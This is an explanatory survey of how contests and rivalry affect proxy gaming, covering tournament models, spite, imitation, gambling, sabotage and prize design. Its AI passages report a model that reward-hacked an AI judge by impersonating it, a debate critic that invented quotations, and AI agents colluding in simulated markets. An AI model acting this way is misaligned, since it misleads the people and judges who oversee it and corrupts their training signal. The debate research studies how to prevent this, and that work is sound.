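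An employer can offset the effect of luck by increasing the prize. Lazear and Rosen show that, for workers who are indifferent to risk, the right prizes produce the same investment as the right payment per unit. They add that such a contest works only if chance plays a large enough part. But their result doesn't cover gaming, because in their model the output that wins the contest is also what the firm sells.

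Comparing agents with one another removes much of the effect of luck they share, such as a recession that lowers every salesperson's figures. In the model in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, where workers dislike risk, the best individual contracts do better than the best contest if there is no shared luck, but the contest does better if shared luck varies enough. Competition is useful in that case because rivals' scores contain information about the conditions everyone faced, which improves the measure.

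### Where the equivalence breaks down

The argument that a rival makes no difference applies to agents who maximise an expected margin and cannot affect their rivals' scores. It fails under four conditions.

- *Agents can affect their rivals.* E[M₂] then depends on what agent 1 does, and lowering it by one point is worth as much as gaining a point.
- *Outcomes are random and only the winner gains.* An agent that is behind may prefer a gamble that lowers its expected score but improves its chance of finishing first.
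- *The designer rescales scores within the group.* If the designer subtracts the average and divides by the spread, scores of 10 and 10.01 earn the same rewards as scores of 10 and 20.
- *Survival depends on rank.* Selection can then preserve methods with a lower average score, as it did in the simulation of bad science when lucky, careless laboratories earned the most.

In all four cases, behaviour can change while the measure stays the same, so the measure alone cannot explain all of the damage.

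### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formally separates the two sources of damage. In a *delegation game*, several people (the principals) each hand a decision to a machine (the agent), and the machines then interact. One set of payoffs describes what the agents pursue, and another describes what the principals want. *Control* fails when an agent does not act as its principal would wish. *Cooperation* fails when the agents do badly together, even if each serves its own principal.

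In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beachfront 2, but congestion takes 3 off each car's value if both choose the motorway, or 2 if both choose the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4. When the passengers want exactly what their cars pursue, this loss is purely a failure of cooperation. If one passenger would have preferred the beachfront, it is also a failure of control.

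Sourbut and colleagues analyze each kind of failure in terms of two quantities, alignment (whether the preferences agree) and capability (how well the agents pursue them). They prove that the four quantities can vary independently and use them to bound how far the principals fall short of the best achievable outcome. They also construct a game in which the only equilibrium loses almost all of the possible welfare even though both agents are perfectly competent and perfectly aligned with their principals, so removing every proxy gap would not help.

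The same distinction applies to the prize and the payment per point. With the original gaming change, which has a lead of 1, and again with K = 10, b = 5 and w = 1, both agents game under both schemes. Each agent's total, counting its reward and the true value it cares about, is as follows.

| Reward | Both honest | Both game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per proxy point | 66 | 69 |
| Prize of 10 | 16 | 14 |

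When the agents are paid per point, they are better off if both game the measure, and the designer's loss is a failure of control. When they compete for the prize, both would be better off if both stayed honest, but each gains by gaming alone. The loss is then partly a failure of cooperation, which the agents could avoid with an enforceable agreement. Agents that don't value the true objective would have no reason to make one, because they split the prize equally whether both game or both stay honest.

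## The view that competition can serve the true objective

A rival raises the score an agent has to beat, but it can also help the person scoring them. It may reveal something another agent would rather hide, or show how much of a score came from conditions every agent faced. So competition could narrow the proxy gap even if none of the competitors cares about the true objective.

### Advisers with different biases

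*Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a general version of this argument. A user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world, and can consult several AI agents that know more. Each agent has its own preferences about what the user does. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the agents' payoffs comes close to the user's own. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the *convex hull*. In symbols, there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative, that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

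|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state y. Here u is the user's payoff, Uᵢ is agent i's, and ε is the largest error in the match. No single agent has to be close to the user. For example, a doctor might consult several AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company and biased towards that company's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, their biases can cancel out in the average, which leaves only the preference for better treatment that the systems share.

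A courtroom example from the same paper shows why this helps. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer both know the truth, and their payoffs depend on the verdict.

| | Guilty, convicted | Guilty, acquitted | Innocent, convicted | Innocent, acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defence lawyer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
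| Judge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal, so neither shares the judge's aims. But the judge's payoff is always the sum of theirs, which is twice their average. Doubling every payoff does not change anyone's preferences, so the average matches the judge's preferences exactly and ε is zero.

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other and reports in the way that would work best on a judge with no other adviser. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because an uninformed judge convicts. The defence lawyer reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. A report of innocence then leaves the judge with even odds of guilt, and the judge acquits because ties are broken in favour of acquittal. The judge's expected payoff is 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone, and the prosecutor's is only 2/3.

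The prosecutor could raise this payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by telling the truth. In a Nash equilibrium, neither lawyer can gain by changing strategy alone, so the prosecutor must get at least 4/3. The defence lawyer could secure 2/3 by telling the truth, so must get at least that. These minimums add up to 2, which is the most the judge can get, so in every equilibrium the judge convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent.

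The paper proves three general results. In all of them, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agents commit to a way of conversing before the user talks to them.

- *The user can learn the best action.* Suppose a single, perfectly aligned agent could lead the user to the best action, given everything that the two of them know. Then in every equilibrium the user does at least as well as with that agent, minus 2ε. The user has to know how each agent converses and respond optimally.
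- *The user is less strategic.* The user honestly reports an estimate of each action's value in every round, then chooses at random, favouring the actions that look better. This version also assumes that the user's information is worth less once the agents' information is known, and vice versa. The user falls short of the ideal by at most 2ε, plus an estimation error that shrinks in longer conversations, plus (log n)/λ. Here n is the number of actions and λ is how strongly the user favours the better ones.
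- *The user picks one agent after a trial.* The user works out the expected payoff from each agent and then consults only the best. The loss compared with a perfectly aligned agent is again at most 2ε, with no further assumption about who knows what.

The last result is the closest to an ordinary market, but even there an agent's payoff depends on what the user finally does, and being chosen earns it nothing by itself. So none of the three results covers agents that want the top score regardless of what the user does, as they would when competing for a first-place prize.

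The paper also tests whether mixtures of AI systems come closer to people's preferences than single systems do. A language model rated films under 100 rewordings of one prompt, and the target was the average rating by human viewers. The best weighted average had about 71% lower squared error than the best single version. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so the improvement depended on the weights. On 1,000 moral scenarios the reduction was about 52%, but the target judgments in that test also came from a language model.

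Simulations of the version in which the user picks one agent used up to six agents and three to nine possible actions. The user's payoff never fell below the predicted bound, but sometimes equaled it. Adding a second agent usually raised the user's lowest equilibrium payoff substantially. In the film simulation, when the agents took turns improving their offers, about a quarter of the groups reached a better result for the user than the worst equilibrium. These games were small enough for a computer to search for every relevant equilibrium, but a real market might never reach one.

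### Shared flaws, private deals and users who cannot tell

Competition between the drug companies' systems would not help if they all favoured drugs over surgery, because every mixture of their payoffs would share that bias. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* calculates how many flawed agents would be enough if their errors were independent and averaged out to zero. With ten actions and ten states, 415 agents would give a 95% chance that their unweighted average is within 0.1 of the user's payoff for every combination of action and state. The guarantee would still allow the user to lose up to 0.2.

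Errors in real models are often far from independent. *SLMJury (2026)* had small language models judge whether answers were correct, then tested every possible panel of three drawn from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

The theorems consider only one agent changing its strategy at a time, but agents might also make deals with one another. If the mixture matches the user's payoffs exactly and the user already gets the best possible result, no change can benefit every agent in the mixture, because the weighted total of their payoffs is already at its maximum. But agents that can pay one another may still find a profitable deal. Suppose the user's payoff is three quarters of agent 1's plus one quarter of agent 2's, and a deal would lower agent 1's payoff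 by 1 and raise agent 2's by 2. If agent 2 pays 1.5 to agent 1, each agent gains 0.5 and the user loses 0.25. Language-model agents have colluded in simulated markets, so this is a practical risk.

The user also has to know which agent is best. When prices are fixed, for instance, hospitals have to attract patients through quality, but patients can respond only to the quality they can see. If users choose the agent that seems most helpful, seeming helpful becomes the proxy, and the guarantee no longer applies.

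### Subtracting the luck that rivals share

Comparison can also make a score more accurate. Suppose one teacher's class would average 71 on an ordinary exam and another's would average 70, because the first teacher is slightly better. This year's exam is unusually hard and lowers every mark by 5, so the classes average 66 and 65. A head teacher who sees only the 66 cannot tell whether the teaching was poor or the exam was hard. Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference of 1, however hard the exam was.

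Economists call this *relative performance evaluation*. Bengt Holmström, co-author of the model of workers with several tasks, showed that competition is valuable only for what rivals' results reveal about shared conditions.

The comparison has a cost, because it brings in the rival's individual luck. Let each score be

M = q + s + u

where q is the agent's quality, s is luck that all agents share, and u is luck that affects only one agent. Subtracting a rival's score removes s but leaves two individual errors. The table shows the standard deviation of the error for two mixes of luck, when the evaluator uses the raw score, subtracts one rival's score, or subtracts the average score of ten rivals.

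| Shared luck | Individual luck | Raw score | Minus one rival | Minus the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 5.2 |

Comparing agents makes the measure much more accurate when most luck is shared, and adding more agents improves it further. But comparing two agents makes it less accurate when most luck is individual.

Comparison also removes the effect of any gaming that the agents share. If both teachers replace some of their lessons with exam drills and each class gains 5 marks, the difference between the classes is still 1 mark, so the head teacher would see no change even if both classes had learned less. Subtraction removes a shared rise whether it comes from drilling or from an easy exam, so it can correct the ranking of the teachers while hiding a decline in teaching.

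### Effort that leaves everyone in the same place

A ranking can stay accurate even when everyone works to raise their place in it. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) models a school that admits a fixed share of its applicants according to their scores. A score depends on skill, which is fixed, and on effort. Applicants want only to get in, with as little effort as possible. In equilibrium, their chances of admission are the same as if the school had ranked them by skill alone. A more skilled applicant can match a less skilled rival's score with less effort, so those ahead do just enough to stop those below from overtaking them.

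For example, suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a score equals skill multiplied by the square root of effort. An applicant's payoff is 1 if they get a place and 0 if they don't, minus the square of their effort. The school has room for 20% of applicants. The strongest applicant who misses out has a skill of almost exactly 1.6 and would be willing to put in an effort of up to 1 for a place. That effort would give a score of 1.6, so everyone who gets in has to score at least 1.6. Even the most skilled applicant has to put in an effort of 0.64, which lowers their payoff by 0.41.

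The table compares this rule with two lotteries that admit the same number of people.

| Admission rule | Average score of those admitted | Average score of all applicants | Cost of effort as a share of the value of the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% get in | 1.60 | 0.32 | 65% |
| Lottery among the top 40% | 1.01 | 0.40 | 39% |
| Lottery among everyone | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Whether this effort is worthwhile depends on what it produces. Liu and colleagues assume that a higher score reflects something the school and society value, such as learning, in which case the contest for places makes people learn more. If applicants spend the same effort on exam tricks, they use up 65% of the value of the places and finish in the same order they started. The school still admits the most able people, but the scores overstate what they know. Competition can therefore widen the proxy gap without making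 the selection worse.

A lottery among the top 40% gives each applicant in that group only a 50% chance of a place, so they have less reason to compete. Admitted students have lower scores, but the average score of all applicants rises because twice as many people have a reason to work. A lottery among everyone removes the incentive. Liu and colleagues also show that randomness can sometimes benefit the school. If a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest, offering three different probabilities of admission can produce higher scores among those admitted than taking the top group. Braganza's partial lotteries use the same principle to weaken competition for a poor proxy.

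If some applicants have better schools or more coaching, the same effort earns them a higher score. The ranking then reflects advantage as well as skill, and disadvantaged applicants need more effort to win the same place. More randomness reduces this difference in effort among the strongest applicants.

Competition causes a further problem when the school also values creativity but can't measure it. If applicants divide a fixed amount of effort between creativity and the exam, competition moves effort towards the exam, as a bonus did in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. In a preliminary extension, Liu and colleagues find that a school that cares enough about creativity does better with some randomness.

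### Rivals who expose each other's gaming

An agent that wants to win has a reason to look for faults in its rival's work, including faults that the judge would miss. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this motive to train AI systems. In their method, called *debate*, two systems argue in front of a judge who may know less than either, and each earns its reward by winning. One side's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both benefit from a deal within a debate.

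The best recent evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's judgments supply the reward for training another. The researchers trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They did not use the correct answers in training but could use them to check what the model had learned.

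In the ordinary runs, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned tricks such as adding comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

In the debate runs, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. If a fraction *r* of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was *r* and the critic's was 1 − *r*. The judge stayed much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than in the ordinary runs, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% in the ordinary runs and 77.3% when the reward came directly from the correct answers. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on training solutions, so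 slower learning may explain part of the delay in gaming.

A preliminary experiment in the same study suggests that rivalry without a critic can make gaming worse. The judge compared two solutions to a problem, and the one it picked earned 1 while the other earned 0. Kenton and colleagues had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool. Instead, the model learned to game the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. Both this contest and the debate rewarded beating a rival, but only the debate gave the judge an argument about what might be wrong.

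The critic also works towards a proxy, because it is rewarded for persuading the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to favour. Limits of between 50 and 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic rarely did so by the end of training, because attacking them brought more reward. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable.

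Debate helps only if the judge can use what the critic adds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without any training. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule.

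Debate between AI systems can also help people judge claims more accurately. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

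But a persuasive style can work for either side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side of debates about detective stories, using devices such as jargon and faulty logic. Across 369 participants, the changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

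### The questions in dispute

Researchers still disagree about whether comparing agents changes which actions are rewarded when the measure and the strength of the incentive are held constant. It is also unclear whether more rivals widen the gap between the measure and the goal. A larger field makes it easier to remove the effect of shared luck from the scores, and may include agents whose biases offset one another. But the judge also chooses among more scores that contain errors, and the winner may be the agent whose score contains the largest error.

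The remaining dispute is over whether the harm comes from competition or from what judges cannot see. If it comes from what judges cannot see, giving them better information should remove it even though the agents still compete. If it comes from competition, replacing the contest with an equally strong reward for each agent's own score should reduce it even though the judges see no more than before. The mathematics experiments give some support to both explanations, since having to beat another solution made gaming worse and adding a critic reduced it.

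## Harming rivals and taking bad gambles in order to win

An agent rewarded for beating a rival may lower its own score on purpose or take a gamble that lowers it on average, whereas an agent rewarded for its own score has no reason to do either. This can happen even when the proxy measures the true objective perfectly, so a better measure would not prevent it.

### Losing a little so that a rival loses more

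Suppose two agents each choose between actions A and B. The table gives agent 1's score, followed by agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

An agent that switches from A to B lowers its own score by 1 point and its rival's by 3, whatever the rival does. Agents that maximise their own scores therefore both choose A and get 5 each. If the designer rewards the margin over the rival instead, switching to B improves an agent's margin by 2 points, so both choose B and tie at 1 each. A prize for finishing first has the same effect.

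If the designer values exactly what the scores measure, total value falls from 10 to 2 while the proxy gap stays at zero. No payment per point could cause this loss, because B always lowers the agent's own score. In the earlier example of the honest and gaming changes, by contrast, a large enough payment per point did the same damage as a prize.

Biologists call this kind of behaviour *spite*. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024) describes a measure of it that John Morgan and Kenneth Steiglitz proposed in 2003. An agent's payoff is its own score minus β times its rival's, where β is the "degree of spite". At β = 0 the agent cares only about its own score, and at β = 1 it cares only about the margin. In the game above, even a fairly mild concern with the rival's score, any β above 1/3, makes B the better choice.

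The economist Mark Schaffer showed in the late 1980s that selection can favour spite even if nobody intends it. In a small population, a newcomer with a different way of acting also changes the scores of the agents it competes with. Let π(x, y) be the score of an agent that chooses x against a rival that chooses y. An action x* is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* for a finite population if

π(x*, x) ≥ π(x, x*) for every alternative x.

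In the game above, B passes this test and A fails it, because B scores 4 against A while A scores only 2. Rearranging the condition gives π(x*, x) − π(x, x*) ≥ 0, which means that a player using x* never scores less than its opponent. Schaffer's stable actions are therefore the same ones two margin-maximising agents would settle on.

*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives a similar example, where each agent gets 4 if both choose A and nothing if both choose B. A again gives an agent a higher score whatever the other chooses, but B is the only stable action. The paper also proves that every symmetric game with two actions has a stable one. With three or more actions there may be none, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to another.

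Spite of this kind becomes less useful as the number of rivals grows. Suppose *N* agents play the game above, each meeting every other agent once, and compare their total scores. Whatever the other agents choose, an agent that always chooses A finishes *N* − 4 points ahead of one that always chooses B. With three agents B wins by 1 point, with four they tie, and with five A wins by 1. An agent that chooses B takes 3 points from each rival, but it can't reduce the points those rivals earn when they meet one another.

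### Copying the most profitable firm

The result is different when a single action harms every rival at once, as when a firm floods a market and lowers the price for everyone. In a simple example, two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 1 to make, and the price is 13 minus the firms' combined output. If each firm maximises its own profit given the other's output, each produces 4 units. The table shows what happens if one firm then raises its output and the other copies whichever firm earned more.

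| Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 6 | 0 | −7 | −6 |

When firm 1 raises its output from 4 to 5, its profit falls from 16 to 15, but its rival's falls further, to 12. Firm 2 sees that firm 1 earned more and copies it. The firm that sells more earns more as long as the price is above cost, so output keeps rising until each firm makes 6 units. At that point the price equals the cost of production and neither firm makes a profit.

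In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) proved that identical firms that copy the most profitable one, and occasionally make mistakes, produce this competitive quantity in the long run, even if none of them wants to harm the others. Competition to outlast rivals may lead to a similar outcome. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) challenged the economist Milton Friedman's conjecture that the firms that survive are those that behave as if they maximised profit. A firm that gives up some profit to harm its rivals more than itself may lower its own chance of survival but still be more likely to survive than they are.

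The firms in the table lose their entire combined profit of 32. Consumers gain 40, because the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay for it rises from 32 to 72. Society is therefore better off by 8. Whether spite does harm depends on whose benefit is the true objective. A regulator who cares about consumers may welcome a contest that eliminates the firms' profits.

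*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the result to settings where there may be no consumers to benefit. Suppose the firms in the table are fishing crews, output is days at sea, and price is the catch per day. Eight days at sea yield a catch of 40, but twelve yield only 12 because the crews have depleted the stock. Copying, which gave consumers cheaper goods in the earlier example, leaves everyone with less fish in this one.

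Another of Schipper's examples is a contest in which each side's chance of a prize is proportional to what it spends. If the prize is worth 100 and each of two contestants maximises its own expected gain, each spends 25. If each maximises its margin over the other, each spends 50, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth.

An agent that copies the winner can also trap a rival that tries to exploit it. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) considers the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 3 points each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get nothing. Suppose one driver starts by swerving, then copies whichever move did better in the previous round. An opponent who wants to beat the copier drives straight every time, wins the first round by 3 points and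 gets nothing from then on, because the copier now drives straight too. Over 100 rounds that opponent scores 4, whereas one who cared only about their own total would swerve every time and score 300.

It is less clear how often real competitors behave this way. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed that the slightest difference in costs between firms undermines Vega-Redondo's proof. But when they tested this in laboratory markets, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well. In another experiment, Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that players were attracted to imitation at first but learned to move away from it.

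Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, let firms change how they decide as well as how much they produce. A firm can copy the most profitable rival or choose the output that would have maximised its own profit last period. Firms tend to adopt whichever rule has earned more on average. When all firms copy, they produce the competitive quantity and earn little, so a single firm that tries the other rule by mistake can lead them all to switch. Both the competitive outcome and the more profitable one can then persist in the long run. Firms that compare rules by long-run earnings can therefore escape the low-profit outcome, even though they still learn from one another.

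### Gambling from behind

An agent can also lose value in a contest without affecting its rival. Suppose the agent trails by 2 points with one move left. It can make a safe move that adds 1 point, or a gamble that adds 3 points with probability 1/4 and otherwise subtracts 5.

| Move | Average change in score | Average final margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gamble | −3 | −5 | 1/4 |

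An agent that maximises its own score or its average margin makes the safe move, while an agent rewarded for finishing first takes the gamble. Rewarding either margin or rank can lead to spite, but of the two, only rewarding rank leads to this gamble. A fixed target 2 points above the agent's current score would also make it gamble.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) analyses a longer race in which two contestants can see each other's progress and can each advance steadily or take risks. The follower always takes the risky option, however poor its average return, until the gap grows so wide that they give up. The leader plays safe if the risky option is no better on average than steady progress. If it is somewhat better, the leader also takes risks when the follower is close to giving up, hoping to end the race.

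Gambling doesn't require anyone to be behind. In Seel and Strack (2012), *Gambling in Contests*, every contestant starts with the same value, x₀, and privately watches it move at random. At time *t* it is

X = x₀ + μt + σB

where μ is the average change per unit of time, σ is the size of the random movements and B is a standard random walk in continuous time. Contestants can stop whenever they like, and have to stop if their value reaches zero. The one who stops at the highest value wins. Seel and Strack have in mind fund managers who compete for a bonus, or firms in a declining industry that invest in risky projects to outlast each other.

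If μ is negative, waiting loses money on average, so a contestant paid in proportion to the final value would stop at once. But suppose everyone else stops at 100. A contestant who carries on until reaching 101 or going bankrupt will almost always reach 101 and win, so everyone stopping at once is not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, contestants spread their stopping points so that no rival can gain by stopping earlier or later.

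With *n* contestants and a fair gamble (μ = 0), the probability that one of them finishes at or below x is

F(x) = (x / (n x₀))^(1/(n − 1))

up to a maximum of n x₀. The next table shows what this implies when everyone starts at 100.

| Contestants | Highest possible finish | Median finish | Average finish | Average finish of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 133 |
| 3 | 300 | 75 | 100 | 180 |
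| 5 | 500 | 31 | 100 | 278 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 526 |

Contestants gamble more when they have more rivals. With ten contestants, the winner finishes with more than five times the starting value on average, while half the field loses at least 98% of it. The average across the field stays at the starting value of 100 only because the gamble is fair.

When the gamble is unfavourable, the average falls as well. The loss is greatest when the gamble is moderately bad, because contestants stop almost immediately if it is very bad, and if it is nearly fair they play for a long time but lose little per unit of time. With two contestants, the largest average loss is about 9% of the starting value. In an extension with unequal starting values, the weaker contestant takes more risk and may lose everything before reaching the stronger one's starting value.

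*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) tested these predictions with 240 students. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 every quarter of a second. In the contest, the student who stopped at the higher number won €1.50. In a comparison task without a rival, the chance of winning the same prize was the final number divided by 30, so the best strategy was to stop immediately.

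| Chance of an upward move | Did not stop at once: contest | Did not stop at once: no rival | Average finish: contest | Average finish: no rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 47% | 82.0% | 79.2% | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| 33.75% | 26.2% | 36.2% | 14.7 | 14.4 |

The students gambled in the contest, and lost the most when the gamble was moderately bad, as the theory predicts. But they gambled about as much without a rival, so the contest can't explain most of their gambling. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people may have a taste for risk, and that contest incentives may even displace it when the odds are very poor. Some of the other experiments they review show clearer effects of rivalry. In one, the best strategy was to take no risk, but people took more risk as the contest became more competitive.

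### Gambling on the judge's mistakes

If the gamble changes the work itself, the designer loses value on average, but a perfect proxy still scores the work correctly. A gamble on how the evaluator will judge the work can make the score differ from the work's value.

Suppose an agent has written a report that deserves 10 points, and its rival's report deserves and receives 12. The agent can correct some small errors, which raises both the report's quality and its score to 11. Or it can rewrite the report so obscurely that the quality falls to 5. Three times out of four the judge recognises this and gives the report 5 points, but one time in four the judge mistakes the obscurity for depth and gives it 13. An agent that wants a high average score corrects the errors, because rewriting would average only 7 points. An agent that only wants to win rewrites the report, because 11 points would still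 lose to 12. When the gamble succeeds, the winning report has a proxy gap of 8, and the designer has chosen work worth 5 over work worth 12.

In a contest of this kind, an agent that is behind is certain to lose if the judge is accurate, so it benefits from work that the judge is likely to misjudge in either direction. The gaming described earlier reliably raised the score, but here the average score falls from 11 to 7. To someone auditing average scores, the agent would seem to have simply become worse at the task.

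In 2002 the economist Hans Hvide added this possibility to Lazear and Rosen's contest model by letting contestants raise the variability of their measured performance without penalty. Embrey and colleagues report that, in equilibrium, contestants put in no effort and choose unlimited variability. Effort disappears because the result becomes so random that working harder hardly changes a contestant's chance of winning. Real agents can't usually make their scores infinitely variable, but the model shows that a designer can't always rely on luck to soften a contest, because the contestants may control how much luck there is.

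### Sabotage

An agent can also win by damaging a rival's work. When workers compete for promotion, a larger prize encourages them to produce more, but also to damage their colleagues' work. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) uses this to explain why firms often keep pay differences small, even though their best workers may resent it.

A simple version shows how this limits the best prize. Suppose moving one unit ahead of a rival is worth *m* to a worker. Producing *e* units costs the worker *e*²/2, and destroying *s* units of the rival's output costs *s*². The worker raises each until the next unit costs *m*, which gives *e* = *m* and *s* = *m*/2. Both workers do the same, so neither gets ahead, and each is left with a net output of *m*/2.

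If sabotage were impossible, the best value of *m* would be 1, giving a surplus of 0.5 per worker after the cost of effort. With sabotage, the same incentive produces a loss of 0.25 per worker. The best value of *m* falls to 1/3, which gives a surplus of 0.08. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best difference between the winner's and loser's pay falls from about 3.5 to about 1.2, using the earlier formula for the value of an extra point.

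Sabotage can affect a proxy in two ways. If an agent ruins its rival's work, the rival's low score is accurate, but it no longer shows how good the rival would have been. If the agent plants false evidence, such as fake bad reviews, the rival's score falls even though its work is as good as before. Either way, the designer may choose the wrong agent. According to *Sabotage in contests* (2015), a survey of theory and experiments, most sabotage targets the most able contestant, so sabotage is most likely to mislead a designer who uses the contest to find the best one. The survey adds that the possibility of sabotage makes contestants put less effort into productive work.

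Having more rivals may reduce an agent's temptation to harm them. An agent that damages one of fifty rivals bears the whole burden of doing so, while the other forty-nine also benefit. But if it can damage all of them at once, for instance by corrupting data they share, having more rivals does not reduce the temptation in this way.

### What flatter prizes achieve and what they cost

Agents benefit from all of these actions because the winner gets more than the loser, so an obvious remedy is to make the rewards more equal. How well this works depends on what else the agents could lose.

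If rank alone determines the reward, a smaller prize changes neither the choice of B in the first game nor the last-minute gamble, because both harmful actions improve the agent's chance of winning and its reward doesn't otherwise depend on its score. Suppose the designer also pays 1 for each point. Choosing B then costs the agent 1 and raises its expected winnings by half the prize, so it is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than 2. Taking the gamble instead of the safe move costs the agent 4 on average and wins the prize a quarter of the time, so it is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than 16. Seel and Strack also observe that paying in proportion to absolute performance would avoid the gambling in their model. But if the score is a poor proxy, paying for each point brings back the incentive to game it.

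A designer who has to pay by rank can spread the same money over more ranks. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, study this in Seel and Strack's model. They call one set of prizes more unequal than another with the same total if the top rank, the top two together, the top three together and so on receive at least as much money. They prove that more unequal prizes make contestants gamble for longer on average, whether or not the gamble is favourable. More unequal prizes lower average performance when the drift μ is negative, raise it when μ is positive and leave it unchanged when μ is zero.

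The next table applies their formulas to ten contestants who all start at 100. The gamble is unfavourable enough that a contestant who tried to double the starting value before losing everything would succeed 40% of the time, compared with 50% in a fair gamble.

| Who shares the prize money | Average finish | Average finish of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| First place only | 66 | 295 |
| Top five equally | 91 | 170 |
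| Everyone except last place | 99 | 109 |

Sharing the money among the top five removes almost three quarters of the average loss, but the winner finishes much lower. Nutz and Zhang prove that giving everything to first place produces the best top performance, whatever the drift. A city that wants one outstanding design for a concert hall might accept many failed entries to get it, while an investor with money in all ten funds would prefer flatter prizes. The best rule for results in the middle of the field is less obvious. With ten contestants and a fair gamble, the fifth-placed contestant does best when the top seven share the money equally.

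The advantage of a single large prize also requires the winner's score to reflect the quality of the work. If the gambles affect only how the evaluator scores the work, an average winning score of 295 may come from work no better than anyone else's, and the designer has accepted the downsides of gambling without getting outstanding work.

Flatter prizes also weaken effort in Lazear and Rosen's model, where the difference between the prizes makes people work. In some contests, however, unequal prizes discourage effort. Nutz and Zhang cite a model in which each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, and contestants work less as prizes become more unequal. In Liu's race, too, giving everything to the winner is best only if the designer has a small budget.

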